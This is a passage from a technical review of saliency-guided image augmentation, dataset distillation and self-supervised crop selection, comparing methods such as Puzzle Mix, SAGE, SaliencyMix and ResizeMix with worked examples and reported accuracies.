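| Dog image's saliency | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cat image's saliency | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Image shown | Dog | Dog | Cat | Cat |

The mask shows whichever image is more salient in each region. The visible saliency is 0.8 from the dog image and 0.4 from the cat image, but the cat image's most salient region is hidden behind the dog. Swapping the cat image's two left-hand regions brings that region into view and raises the total from 1.2 to 1.5. Puzzle Mix makes the swap if the penalty for moving the regions is less than 0.3. The label is half dog and half cat with or without the swap.

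If the region that scores 0.5 is a sofa cushion and the cat's face is in the bottom left, the swap hides the face and shows the cushion, but the label is still half "cat". Moving content can therefore make an otherwise harmless error in the map harmful.

Kim and colleagues warn that saliency "can be noisy", and they guard against isolated errors by averaging the map over regions of 56 by 56 pixels. A single pixel with 100 times the usual score then raises its region's average by only about 3%. But averaging would not remove a high score across the whole cushion.

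Puzzle Mix also tested the mixed images on an ordinary trained classifier. The classifier's top two predictions matched the two labels more often for Puzzle Mix images than for images from the other mixing methods compared. This shows that a classifier can usually still detect evidence for both classes, but not that the evidence comes from the labelled objects. If the classifier recognises huskies by snow, an image that keeps the snow and loses the husky can pass the test.

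*Co-Mixup* (2021) extends the search to a whole batch. It chooses which images to combine at the same time as it chooses their masks:

xₘ = Σᵢ zₘᵢ ⊙ xᵢ

The mask zₘᵢ sets how much of input image i appears at each place in output image m, so one output can include parts of more than two inputs. The search rewards both visible saliency and differences between outputs. Without the second reward, it could keep reusing the same few salient regions.

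Co-Mixup also uses gradient maps. Because it chooses from a whole batch, it can combine images whose salient regions don't overlap, without moving anything. The maps don't show whether those regions contain the labelled objects, so a salient cushion can take space from any object in the batch. The reward for variety may limit how many outputs include the cushion.

### Random regions and labels based on saliency

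In *Saliency Grafting*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue against always choosing the most salient region, even when it lies on the labelled object. If every patch shows a dog's head, the classifier learns little about recognising the rest of the dog. They also argue against basing labels on area, since a small patch can cover the whole object in the target image.

Their map comes from the network that they are training. It adds up the absolute values of all the feature maps A_c in the last convolutional layer:

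S = Σ_c |A_c|

Park and colleagues chose this map, which doesn't use the label, because a class-specific map may leave out the labelled object when the network fails to recognise it. Feature maps respond to every object, so they are less likely to miss the labelled one, but they also highlight the others. The network trains without mixing for the first few epochs so that the early, noisy maps aren't used to choose patches.

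Saliency Grafting then selects the regions in three steps:

1. Turn the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, using exp(S/T) for each region and dividing by the total. The setting T controls how strongly high scores dominate.
2. Keep every region whose share is above average.
3. Include each of these regions in the mask M with probability p, which is drawn afresh for each batch.

All regions that pass the second step have the same chance, so the peak has no advantage over other salient regions. The image and label are

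x = M ⊙ x_source + (1 − M) ⊙ x_target

y = λy_source + (1 − λ)y_target, where λ = I_source / (I_source + I_target)

I_source = ‖S_source ⊙ M‖₂ / ‖S_source‖₂

I_target = ‖S_target ⊙ (1 − M)‖₂ / ‖S_target‖₂

The double bars mean squaring the values, adding them and taking the square root. I_source measures how much of the source's saliency is in the pasted regions, and I_target measures how much of the target's saliency remains visible. One labelling rule from the OA-CutMix experiments has the same form, but it compares the visible fraction of each object using object masks instead of saliency.

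Suppose four regions of a cat image score 4, 3, 0 and 0, and the same regions of a dog image score 0, 3, 4 and 0. With T set to 1, the cat image's shares are about 71%, 26%, 1% and 1%, so its first two regions are above the 25% average. The table gives the label share for "cat" for each possible mask.

| Regions pasted | "Cat" by area | "Cat" by saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| First | 25% | 44% |
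| Second | 25% | 43% |
| Both | 50% | 56% |

If the map is right, these labels are an improvement, because pasting the first region includes the most important part of the cat, which arguably should count for more than a quarter of the label.

If the first region contains a lamp and only the second contains the cat, random selection helps, because the second region will sometimes appear without the lamp. But when only the lamp appears, "cat" still gets 44% of the label, compared with 25% under the area rule. The same map chooses the patch and sets the label, so an error in one makes the other worse. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on how well the map matches the label.

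### Blending pixel by pixel

Ma, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, replace the patch with a blend whose proportions change across the image. They compute a gradient map for each image, smooth it and normalise it. With s₁ and s₂ as the resulting maps, the mask, image and label are

M = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + ζ)

x = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

y = γy₁ + (1 − γ)y₂, where γ is the average of M

The small constant ζ prevents division by zero. At a pixel where the first image has a saliency of 0.7 and the second 0.1, the mix is about 88% first image. Where both have a saliency of 0.1, each image contributes half, even if both pixels are background.

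When the salient regions overlap, the blend can obscure one or both objects. SAGE therefore shifts the second image before blending. It tries a random 1% of all possible shifts and keeps the one with the most visible saliency:

v = Σ [M ⊙ s₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ s₂]

where s₂ and M are recomputed for each shift.

For instance, take two images, each a row of four pixels with the scores 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Without a shift, every pixel is an equal blend and v is 1. Moving the second image one pixel to the right changes its scores to 0, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which raises v to about 1.53 and the first image's label share to 53%.

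A shift of three pixels gives the same v but pushes most of the second row out of the frame. The second image's label share then falls to 22%, although its most salient pixel is still visible. The rule for choosing shifts does not account for this difference.

SAGE uses the gradient of the training loss, not of the labelled class's score. If signs are ignored, the loss gradient ranks pixels in the same order as the gradient of the class's probability, so it too can be largest on the barn in a photograph labelled "ox". Ma and colleagues report that the loss gradient works better for their purpose. They can also reuse part of the calculation, because the backward pass that produces the map also produces gradients for the network's weights, which SAGE combines with the gradients from the mixed images in each training update.

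When a saliency map peaks in the wrong place, SAGE usually fades the labelled object instead of cutting it out. If the map for a cat image peaks on a sofa, the cat may still be faintly visible under the other image. SAGE also computes part of each training update from the original images with their true labels, and a bad map can't affect that part.

Kang and Kim (2023), in *GuidedMixup*, use nearly the same blend and label formula, but avoid overlaps by choosing which images to pair. They blur each map, scale it to add up to 1 and measure the distance between every two maps in the batch:

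d = √Σ(s₁ − s₂)²

Two identical maps have a distance of 0. Maps with the scores (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) have a distance of 0.85. GuidedMixup starts with the two images whose maps are furthest apart, finds the most distant remaining partner for the second image, and continues until every image has been used once as source and once as target. This may not find the best set of pairs, but it is much faster than an exact search. When the batch size doubles, the number of steps grows about fourfold, compared with eightfold for the exact method.

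One version of GuidedMixup uses the spectral residual and another uses gradient maps. Both can pair the wrong images if a map peaks away from the labelled object. Suppose one photograph has a deer on the left and a road sign on the right, and another has a cat on the left. If the first map peaks on the sign instead of the deer, the salient regions don't appear to overlap, so the method pairs the images and blends the deer with the cat. The spectral-residual version repeats this error throughout training, whereas a gradient map may improve as the classifier learns.

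Kang and Kim designed the method partly to save computation. On bird photographs in batches of 16, its spectral-residual version increased training time by 8% and its gradient version by 89%. Puzzle Mix increased it by 139%, Co-Mixup by 292% and SaliencyMix by 353%.

The last figure is surprising because Uddin and colleagues reported that training on CIFAR-10 took 0.91 hours with SaliencyMix and 0.89 with CutMix. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than the bird photographs, and Kang and Kim ran their comparison without parallel processing. These differences could account for much of the gap.

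### Mixing an image with itself

Every method so far has to divide a label between classes. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *S²-FracMix* by mixing an image with patches of itself, so a photograph of an ox keeps the label "ox". They argue that combining different images disrupts their meaning, and that most saliency-guided methods take too much computation.

The method uses the spectral residual but never looks for the peak:

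1. Cut two patches at random positions, one with half the image's width and height and the other with a quarter.
2. Rescale the saliency scores within each patch to run from 0 to 1, and draw a threshold t between 0.5 and 1.
3. Keep the patch only if at least a fraction 1 − t of its pixels score above t.
4. Blend the patch with a fractal, a pattern that repeats at different scales. The fractal makes up 20% of the blend.
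5. Rotate the patch's salient pixels by up to 30 degrees and blur the rest.
6. Enlarge each patch to the size of the image, average the patches, and blend the result with the original in random proportions.

The last step gives

x_mixed = αx + (1 − α) × (average of the enlarged patches)

with α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The paper describes this as putting salient patches into non-salient regions, but its formulas spread each enlarged patch over the whole image.

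The test in the third step is a weak guide to the object's location because it rescales the scores within each patch. Suppose a patch of bare wall has scores spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.02. After rescaling, they spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction 1 − t of the pixels score above any threshold t, and the patch always passes. A plain patch with a bright bird filling 5% of it passes only when t is at least 0.95, which happens 10% of the time.

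A bad patch matters less than in SaliencyMix because it doesn't bring in another class's label. If the patch shows only wall, the original ox is still in the blend. But α is below 0.2 in a fifth of cases, and the ox may then be faint under the enlarged patch of wall, though the image keeps the full label "ox".

The full training procedure switches at random between this method and three that combine different images (Mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix). Islam and colleagues say that the extra variety improves the classifier. Any gain from the full procedure therefore can't be credited to self-mixing alone.

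In *InstructMixup* (2026), Islam, Mahmood and colleagues extend their earlier method. Rotating and blurring a patch can't give an object a new texture, material or lighting, so they use a generative model to edit the salient part of each patch. They make and store the edits before training, so the generator doesn't have to run during training. The label again stays the same because nothing comes from an image of another class.

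Generative editing adds the risk that the model turns the ox into something else, so InstructMixup runs a trained classifier on each edited patch and discards the edit if the predicted class differs from the label. The researchers intend this as a check on the editing, but it can also catch patches that miss the object. For example, the classifier is unlikely to label an edited patch of road sign "deer", though it could still label a patch of snow "husky" if it has learned to recognise huskies by snow.

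## Choosing crops and condensed training sets by saliency

Dataset distillation chooses its content once, whereas mixing methods cut a new patch each time they use an image. It builds a very small training set meant to train a classifier nearly as well as the full one, so that later training runs need less time and storage. The small set often has ten images per class, which for ImageNet means 10,000 images instead of 1.28 million. *FocusDD* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that ResNet-18 reaches 69.8% accuracy when trained on all of ImageNet and 45.3% when trained on its distilled set of ten images per class.

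Some methods compute artificial images, while others cut pieces out of real photographs and tile them, often four to an image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each of the four pieces has 12,544 pixels. If a bird fills 5% of a photograph and we shrink the whole photograph to fit, the bird takes up 627 pixels, or about 25 by 25. If we first crop the photograph so that the bird fills half of it, the bird takes up 6,272 pixels, but if the crop misses the bird, the piece doesn't show it at all.

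The usual baseline is RDED, a method from 2024. It takes random crops, keeps those that a trained classifier recognises most confidently, and tiles them. It also replaces each label with the classifier's probabilities, known as soft labels. RDED uses no saliency map, but its confidence test rejects many crops that miss the object, so improving on RDED is harder than improving on random crops.

### High activation, low confidence

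Tran, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Dataset Distillation via Non-Critical Region Refinement*, choose their crops in two stages. They compute a class activation map for the labelled class, take random crops and keep the ones with the highest values in the map. From these they select the crops that the trained classifier is least confident about, the opposite of RDED's rule. They argue that hard examples reduce overfitting. (The paper's pseudocode seems to select the crops with the lowest loss, which would be the easiest ones, but the text consistently describes the hardest.)

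After tiling the crops, they alter the pixels to make the classifier more confident in the label. The activation map C controls how much each pixel x can change:

M = max(0, ε − C)

x ← x − M × η × (gradient of the loss)

Here η is the step size. With ε set to 0.6, a pixel with an activation of 0.8 does not change, and one with an activation of 0.1 changes at half the full rate. This keeps the details of the object and fills the background with patterns typical of the class. If the map for a husky peaks on the snow, the method preserves the snow and alters the dog.

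The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten images per class.

| Network and dataset | RDED | New choice of crops | With altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 66.7 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 50.2 | 55.7 |
| ConvNet, ImageNet | 20.4 | 21.2 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 37.1 | 50.4 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 42.6 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 42.0 | 43.2 | 46.1 |

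The ResNet-18 figures in the last column come from the paper's main results, because its comparison of components repeats the ResNet-101 figures in their place. On ImageNet, the new choice of crops adds about one percentage point. Even that gain may not come from saliency, since the method also switches from the easiest crops to the hardest. Tran and colleagues list the method's dependence on the quality of the activation map as a limitation.

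### High-attention regions and whole images

FocusDD uses the attention of a trained vision transformer:

1. Shrink each photograph, run it through the transformer, and average the attention that each patch receives.
2. Find the window with the most attention. Its sides are 80% as long as the photograph's.
3. Score the photograph by adding the transformer's highest class probability to 30 times the window's attention score.
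4. Cut the windows out of the best-scoring photographs at full resolution.
5. Tile three of these crops with one whole, shrunken photograph of the same class, and give each of the four parts a soft label.

Hu and colleagues ran a control on ImageNet, again with ResNet-18 and ten images per class. Accuracy was 45.3% with the most-attended region, 42.6% with a random region and 41.6% with the least-attended region, so choosing by attention added 2.7 points over choosing at random.

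The difference between the random and least-attended regions is small partly because of the window's size. A window 80% as wide and 80% as high as the photograph contains the central 60% in each direction wherever it is placed. If the controls used the default window size, even the least-attended window usually included much of a centred object. A smaller window would be a stricter test of the map.

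Including a whole photograph among the crops also helps. With MobileNet-v2, another classifier, three crops and one whole photograph gave 34.6% accuracy, compared with 32.6% for four crops and 31.8% for four whole photographs. A whole photograph adds context and always includes the object. Soft labels had a larger effect than using crops or including whole photographs. When the researchers added the components one at a time, extracting the key regions raised accuracy from 23.6% to 28.2%, and relabelling the finished images with soft labels raised it from 30.9% to 45.3%.

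### Deciding whether to crop

A crop can also cut off part of a large object, so Li, Li and colleagues (2026) decide for each photograph whether to crop at all in *Foreground-Aware Dataset Distillation via Dual-Path Patch Selection*. They use object masks instead of a saliency map. Grounded SAM2, which, like SAM3, takes a text prompt, marks the labelled object, and they calculate the fraction of the picture it fills.

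Within each class, they crop the 30% of photographs with the smallest fractions, along with any in which Grounded SAM2 finds no object. For each of these they take five random crops and keep the one that a trained classifier recognises best. They squash the other photographs into a square without cropping. They then use the classifier's confidence to choose which of the resulting images enter the final set.

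The method beat RDED by 0.2 to 4.2 points in 23 of 24 combinations of dataset, network and set size, and tied in the other. Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but 23 gains and no losses are unlikely to be chance. Controls on ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds from ImageNet, test the decision itself. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy in per cent.

| Treatment of photographs | 1 per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
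|---|---|---|---|
| Crop all (RDED) | 20.9 | 46.0 | 68.7 |
| Keep all whole | 20.5 | 44.5 | 68.9 |
| Crop the same number at random | 20.2 | 45.4 | 67.8 |
| Crop according to the masks | 22.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 |

Mixing crops with whole photographs at random doesn't help, so the gain comes from knowing how much of each picture the dog fills.

The masks don't determine where the crops go, though. This may explain why accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, was best when the method cropped relatively few photographs. ImageNette's objects are often small, which should make cropping valuable, but Li and colleagues suggest that random crops of these photographs often fail to capture the whole object. Centring the crops on the existing masks would be an obvious remedy. Making the masks for ImageNette's photographs, about 13,000 in all, took 28 minutes on one H100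 processor.

### Saliency in an average of many images

In *Dataset Distillation Based on Saliency-Driven Prototype Alignment*, Zou, Cai and colleagues (2026) generate new images instead of cropping existing ones. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. An encoder first compresses each photograph into a code, a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. Earlier methods group the codes of each class by similarity and average each group into a prototype, which guides the generation of one image. These prototypes include the background as well as the object.

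To give the object more weight, the researchers train ten small classifiers on the codes and compute a map from each with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Each map votes for the cells that score above a threshold, usually 60% of its maximum. If R is 1 for cells with enough votes and 0 elsewhere, the code z becomes

z + α(z ⊙ R)

With α at 0.2, the selected cells become 20% stronger. The grouping step compares codes by squared distance, so a difference in a cell selected in both images counts 1.44 times as much as before.

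On ImageNette, a cell needs only one vote out of ten to be selected. This reduces the risk of missing the object, but it also includes more of the maps' mistakes. If every map had a 10% chance of wrongly marking a background cell, and the errors were independent, the cell would get at least one vote 65% of the time. Requiring two votes would reduce that chance to 26%, and requiring six would nearly eliminate it. Classifiers trained on the same photographs probably share many errors, so stricter voting would help less in practice than these figures suggest.

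Zou and colleagues tested saliency separately from a second stage that adjusts prototypes that are too easy or too hard to classify. Saliency alone raised accuracy on ImageNette from 66.4% to 66.6% with ten images per class, from 71.2% to 73.2% with 20, and from 79.5% to 80.6% with 50. Each figure is the average of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.5 points, so none of the three gains is clear by itself. With both stages, accuracy was 67.9%, 73.9% and 80.9%.

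### Two crops that should show the same thing

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, often by matching its outputs for two crops of one image, as in the experiments by Mishra and colleagues. If one crop shows a dog and the other only carpet, the network learns to treat dogs and carpets alike, but two nearly identical crops teach it very little. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) shows that, for one family of methods, the crops must share content but also differ. The network's ability to match corresponding parts of objects collapsed when the two crops came from different images, and also when they came from the same place in one image.

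Peng and colleagues use saliency to keep the object in both crops. They compute the saliency map by summing the network's own feature maps in its last convolutional layer and rescaling the total to between 0 and 1. They then draw the smallest box around everything above 0.1 and require the centre of each crop to lie inside it. To keep the crops different, they choose centres near the edges of the box more often than near its middle. Compared with uniform sampling, this raises the average squared distance between the two centres, along each side of the box, by 36%.

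The researchers trained each network for 100 epochs on ImageNet, then froze it and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. Guided crops raised accuracy by between 0.25 points (from 61.60% to 61.85% for the SimCLR method) and 1.09 points (from 57.25% to 58.34% for MoCo v1). A higher threshold makes the boxes smaller. On a subset with 200 classes, accuracy fell quickly when the threshold rose above 0.25, which the researchers attribute to the loss of variety.

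Their tests compare the guided crops with ordinary random crops, so part of the gain could come from staying near the middle of the picture. *Hallucination Improves the Performance of Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2023) stays near the middle without a saliency map, by cropping each image to its central part before taking random crops. It also reports that the resulting crops are too similar, and changes the sampling to spread them out.

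As in Saliency Grafting, the network's early maps are unreliable, so Peng and colleagues use random crops for the first fifth of training. *Enhancing Semantic Segmentation with Continual Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2025) avoids the problem by starting from a pretrained network. A small network can provide the map. *A^2* (2026), which takes crops where attention is greatest, finds that smaller self-supervised transformers locate objects better than larger ones.

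In *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations*, Addepalli, Bhogale and colleagues (2022) took their saliency maps from a classifier trained with labels. They accepted a random crop only if its average Grad-CAM score exceeded the average for the whole image. After ten failures, they used a random crop without checking it. The saliency test is mild, because if an object fills 20% of the image and has all the saliency, any crop that is more than 20% object passes.

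On 100 ImageNet classes, choosing crops with saliency maps raised the accuracy of BYOL, a self-supervised method, from 63.64% to 66.72% after 50 epochs. But the classifier that supplied the maps had taken 90 epochs to train, and BYOL with random crops reached 71.02% after 100 epochs. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that the computation is better used for longer training. Their comparison is only approximate, because it counts all epochs equally and an epoch of BYOL takes more computation than an epoch of ordinary training. Someone who already has a suitable classifier also avoids most of the extra work. Even so, a simpler change, training BYOL to also predict how far each crop had been rotated, reached 68.62% after 50 epochs without any saliency map.

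Guided crops may help more when pictures contain several objects. When Mishra and colleagues paired likely object regions with their surroundings, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on ImageNet, from 67.5% to 68.0%, but by 8.8 points on their OpenImages subset. They found these regions with an object-proposal program instead of a saliency map. *Saliency Guided Contrastive Learning on Scene Images* (2023) uses saliency maps in a similar way, taking both crops around the same salient region. This makes the network less likely to learn to match an ox with a barn in the same photograph.

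### What a wrong crop costs

Ordinary training draws a new random crop of each photograph every epoch, so a bad crop appears only once. On ImageNet, an average of 8% of random crops miss the object. At that rate, over 300 epochs the network sees about 24 crops of a photograph without the object and 276 with at least part of its box. A distilled set stores the crop itself. If the crop kept from a photograph labelled "deer" shows only a road sign, the network sees that crop in all 300 epochs, and further random cropping and flipping can't restore the deer.

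Small and large sets may have the same average share of bad crops, but in a small set they can be concentrated in a few classes. Suppose each chosen crop has a 14% chance of missing the object, independently of the others. With ten crops per class, about 15% of classes would have three or more bad ones. With 100 per class, almost no class would have 30 or more. The smallest sets are therefore the most vulnerable to bad crops, and Zou and colleagues found that sets of ten images per class were more sensitive to the saliency settings than sets of 50. Real errors are not independent, however, because a classifier that recognises huskies by snow will make the same mistake in many husky photographs.

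Soft labels reduce the harm from a crop that misses the labelled object. If a crop from a deer image shows only a road sign, a good classifier labels it mostly "street sign", so training on the crop doesn't teach a model that the sign is a deer. The deer class still loses one of its ten examples. With ordinary labels, which Zou and colleagues used on ImageNette, an image without the object is a mislabelled example. Soft labels don't help when the classifier relies on the background, as with huskies and snow.

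The rule for choosing among crops also affects how many of the chosen crops miss the object. RDED and the method of Li and colleagues favour crops that the classifier recognises, which removes many of the misses. Tran and colleagues favour crops with low confidence, which are likely to include those where the activation map was wrong. If 100 crops pass the activation test and ten of them miss the object, choosing the ten with the lowest confidence could select every miss. The later changes to the pixels may repair some of these crops. Tran and colleagues' crops still did better than RDED's, so the problem can't have outweighed the benefits in their tests.

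None of these papers directly measures how much harm a persistent error does, for example by replacing a known number of good crops with bad ones. The closest evidence is FocusDD's 3.7-point gap between the most-attended and least-attended regions. The harm is probably greater than this gap suggests, because the windows were so large.

Methods that update their maps fall between the two extremes. Peng and colleagues redraw their boxes four times during training, so an error lasts for a fifth of the run unless the next map repeats it. On the 200-class subset, accuracy was 64.61% with four updates, 64.11% with a single update halfway through, and 63.43% with random crops. The single update also left half the run without guidance, so the gap between four updates and one isn't due only to outdated boxes.

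One advantage of a fixed set is that people can check it. An ImageNet set with ten images per class and four crops per image contains 40,000 crops. At one second per crop, a person could look for the labelled object in all of them in about 11 hours. Training on the full dataset for 300 epochs uses about 384 million random crops, which is too many to inspect.

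## Whether choosing by saliency improves the trained model

A fair test of saliency compares training runs that differ only in how the method picks patches. Most papers compare a new method with CutMix, but the new method often also changes the labels, the patch's placement or the training schedule, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the saliency map.

### SaliencyMix against CutMix

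SaliencyMix comes close to a fair test because it differs from CutMix only in where it cuts the patch. Uddin and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, with and without ordinary augmentation (small random shifts and left-right flips). The table gives the error in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the spread between runs.

| Network | Ordinary augmentation | No mixing | CutMix | SaliencyMix |
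|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 36.68 ± 0.57 | 34.42 ± 0.27 | 28.73 ± 0.13 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 22.46 ± 0.31 | 19.42 ± 0.23 | 19.29 ± 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 36.48 ± 0.50 | 31.65 ± 0.61 | 24.89 ± 0.39 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 21.58 ± 0.43 | 18.72 ± 0.23 | 18.57 ± 0.29 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | No | 26.06 ± 0.22 | 23.21 ± 0.20 | 19.45 ± 0.32 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 18.80 ± 0.08 | 16.66 ± 0.20 | 16.56 ± 0.17 |

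Without ordinary augmentation, SaliencyMix's error is 3.8 to 6.8 points lower than CutMix's, far more than the spread. With ordinary augmentation, the gains shrink to between 0.10 and 0.15 points, less than the spread in every case. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where the gains are 1.1 to 2.4 points without ordinary augmentation and 0.11 to 0.15 with it. SaliencyMix has the lower error in all six comparisons with ordinary augmentation. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen only once in 64 times, so the improvement is probably real but tiny.

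The small gains are the relevant ones in practice, because almost everyone who trains an image classifier uses random crops or shifts and flips. With these steps and no mixing, ResNet-18 has an error of 22.46%, compared with 28.73% with SaliencyMix alone.

On ImageNet, ResNet-50's error was 21.26% with SaliencyMix and 21.40% with CutMix, and ResNet-101's was 20.09% with SaliencyMix and 20.17% with CutMix. These are each method's best results, not averages over several runs. The 0.14-point difference for ResNet-50 amounts to 70 of the 50,000 validation images. The ResNet-50 figure for CutMix is identical to the one in the original CutMix paper, so Uddin and colleagues may have copied it rather than retrained the network. When they used the ImageNet networks as the starting point for an object detector, its mean average precision over three runs was 78.48 with SaliencyMix, 78.31 with CutMix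 and 76.71 with neither.

They also compared five ways of selecting and placing the patch. Three pasted the source's most salient region onto the target, either in the same position it had in the source, over the target's most salient region, or over the target's least salient region. The other two pasted the source's least salient region over the target's most or least salient region. Keeping the most salient region in the same position gave the lowest error on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. None of the five used a random patch, so the experiment shows that salient patches work better than the least salient ones, but not whether they work better than random ones, which is the practical choice when designing a training method.

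### The ResizeMix controls

Qin and colleagues included random patches in their comparison. They trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and used Grad-CAM to find the most and least salient pixels of each image. They centred the patch on the chosen pixel, breaking ties at random, and shifted it inwards if it crossed the edge. They then varied where the patch came from and where it went.

| Patch from the source image | Position in the target image | Accuracy (%) |
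|---|---|---|
| No mixing | – | 81.20 |
| Random (CutMix) | Same place | 83.40 |
| Random | Least salient | 83.93 |
| Random | Most salient | 83.97 |
| Random | Random | 84.14 |
| Least salient | Random | 83.93 |
| Most salient | Random | 84.07 |
| Whole image, shrunk | Random | 84.31 |

With random placement, salient patches gave 84.07% accuracy and random patches 84.14%, a difference of seven images in a test set of 10,000. The table doesn't report the spread between runs. In Uddin and colleagues' experiments, the same network had a spread of about 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 with ordinary augmentation. If each figure here comes from a single run with a similar spread, two identical set-ups would typically differ by 0.2 or 0.3 points. So the results can't be used to rank the four kinds of patch, but they suggest that any benefit from salient patches is small compared with the 2.9 points gained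 by mixing with random patches.

Placement seems to matter more. Putting a random patch in a random place instead of the same place raised accuracy by 0.74 points, and the other two positions also beat the same place. This conflicts with Uddin and colleagues' finding that the same place works best, although they used salient patches and didn't try random placement.

The last row is ResizeMix, Qin and colleagues' method. It shrinks the whole source image to a fraction τ of its width and height, pastes it at a random position in the target, and gives the source's class a share τ² of the label. With τ = 0.5, the pasted image covers a quarter of the target and its class gets 25% of the label. The pasted image always contains the object, so the method needs no saliency map, but the object can still be too small to recognise. Qin and colleagues draw τ between 0.1 and 0.8, and at 0.1 a CIFAR image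 shrinks to about 3 by 3 pixels, though its class then gets only 1% of the label.

ResizeMix's lead over random patches is only 0.17 points, and it depends on the range of τ. The three other ranges tested gave 83.70%, 83.72% and 83.91%, all below the 84.14% for random patches.

A further experiment tested whether cropping loses information that shrinking keeps, using networks trained on half-size images made by either random cropping or shrinking. On CIFAR-100, training and testing on shrunken images gave 71.90% accuracy, compared with 66.70% for training on random crops and testing on central ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 63.85% and 58.58%. But when the ImageNet network trained on crops was tested on shrunken images, it reached 63.59%, nearly matching the network trained on them. Much of the ImageNet gap may therefore come from information missing from the cropped test images rather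 than from anything the network failed to learn.

ResizeMix also had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the comparison, with 79.00% on ResNet-50, compared with 78.60% for CutMix and 78.74% for SaliencyMix. These leads are not fully reliable, because the CutMix and SaliencyMix figures match the error rates in Uddin and colleagues' table, and the ResizeMix paper used a different batch size and learning rate from theirs. The 1.49-point lead over Puzzle Mix is even less reliable, because Puzzle Mix's 77.51% matches a published result from 100 epochs of training, while ResizeMix trained for 300. Uddin and colleagues list an error rate of 21.24% for Puzzle Mix, which would reduce the lead to 0.24 points.

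### Clean labels and varied patches

Qin and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off in which salient patches are more likely to contain the labelled object but are less varied. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, the last layer of WideResNet-28-10 has an 8-by-8 grid, so each cell covers 16 pixels. If a single cell has the highest score and all its pixels tie, a salient patch has 16 possible centres, compared with 1,024 for a random patch.

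*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) offers some theory on why random patches help. In its simplified model, an image is a list of patches, one containing a feature of the class and the others noise. For Cutout, which blanks out random parts of an image, the proof analyzes the average loss over all possible choices of what to remove.

A small example shows how removal can help a network learn more than one feature. Suppose a network separates dogs from cats, and m is the amount by which the right class's score exceeds the other. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and training pushes m upwards with a strength of

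1 / (1 + e^m)

If the dog's head alone gives m = 5, the strength is only 0.007, so training teaches the network little about the tail. If a random patch hides the head in a quarter of the images and m falls to 0 in those images, the strength there is 0.5. The average over all the images then rises to 0.13, about 19 times as high, and some of that increase helps the network learn to recognise the tail.

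The same reasoning applies to the pasted patch. A random patch sometimes contains an animal's tail without its head, but a patch centred on the peak of an attribution map usually contains whatever the network already recognises best.

Variety can't be the whole explanation, though. SaliencyMix had its largest lead over CutMix without random shifts or flips, which is when its patches are most repetitive. Perhaps a network that sees the same images repeatedly memorises wrong labels more easily, so clean patches matter more, but neither paper tests this.

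### Why the papers disagree about background patches

Uddin and colleagues found that patches from the least salient region led to much higher errors. Qin and colleagues found that such patches lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points compared with salient patches. The experiments differ in several ways at once, so the following explanations for the different results are hypotheses.

"Least salient" may mean different things in the two kinds of map. Uddin and colleagues used image-only maps and took the single least salient pixel, which probably lies in a flat area such as sky. Qin and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps, in which large areas can tie at zero, and chose among the tied pixels at random. This makes their "least salient" patches more varied and may sometimes put them on the object.

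Where the patches were pasted could widen the gap. Uddin and colleagues pasted these patches onto either the most or the least salient part of the target image. On the most salient part, a patch of background can hide the target's object, leaving an image that shows neither class. This happened less often for Qin and colleagues, who pasted at random.

Ordinary augmentation may matter too. It reduced SaliencyMix's lead over CutMix on ResNet-18 from 5.69 points to 0.13. Qin and colleagues probably used it, because their baseline accuracy of 81.20% equals Uddin and colleagues' result with it. If Uddin and colleagues left it out of their five-way test, the omission alone could account for much of the difference.

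Finally, objects nearly fill many CIFAR images, so even a patch from the least salient region may contain part of the object. Qin and colleagues made this more likely by shifting patches inwards at the image edges, so that a 16-pixel patch centred on a corner reaches the middle of a 32-pixel image. SaliencyMix's released code clips such a patch instead, leaving only an 8-pixel square in the corner. Image size can't explain the disagreement by itself, because Uddin and colleagues found their large gap on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size.

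### Keeping the variety and correcting the label

Park and colleagues are also concerned about variety, but their method, Saliency Grafting, still uses the saliency map. It chooses randomly among salient regions and bases the labels on saliency. They tested these two features separately on CIFAR-100, with the fixed and random versions pasting the same number of regions on average. The table gives the error in per cent.

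| Regions | Label | WideResNet-28-10 | PyramidNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most salient | By area | 16.34 | 14.63 |
| Random among the salient | By area | 15.67 | 14.14 |
| Random among the salient | By saliency | 15.32 | 13.94 |

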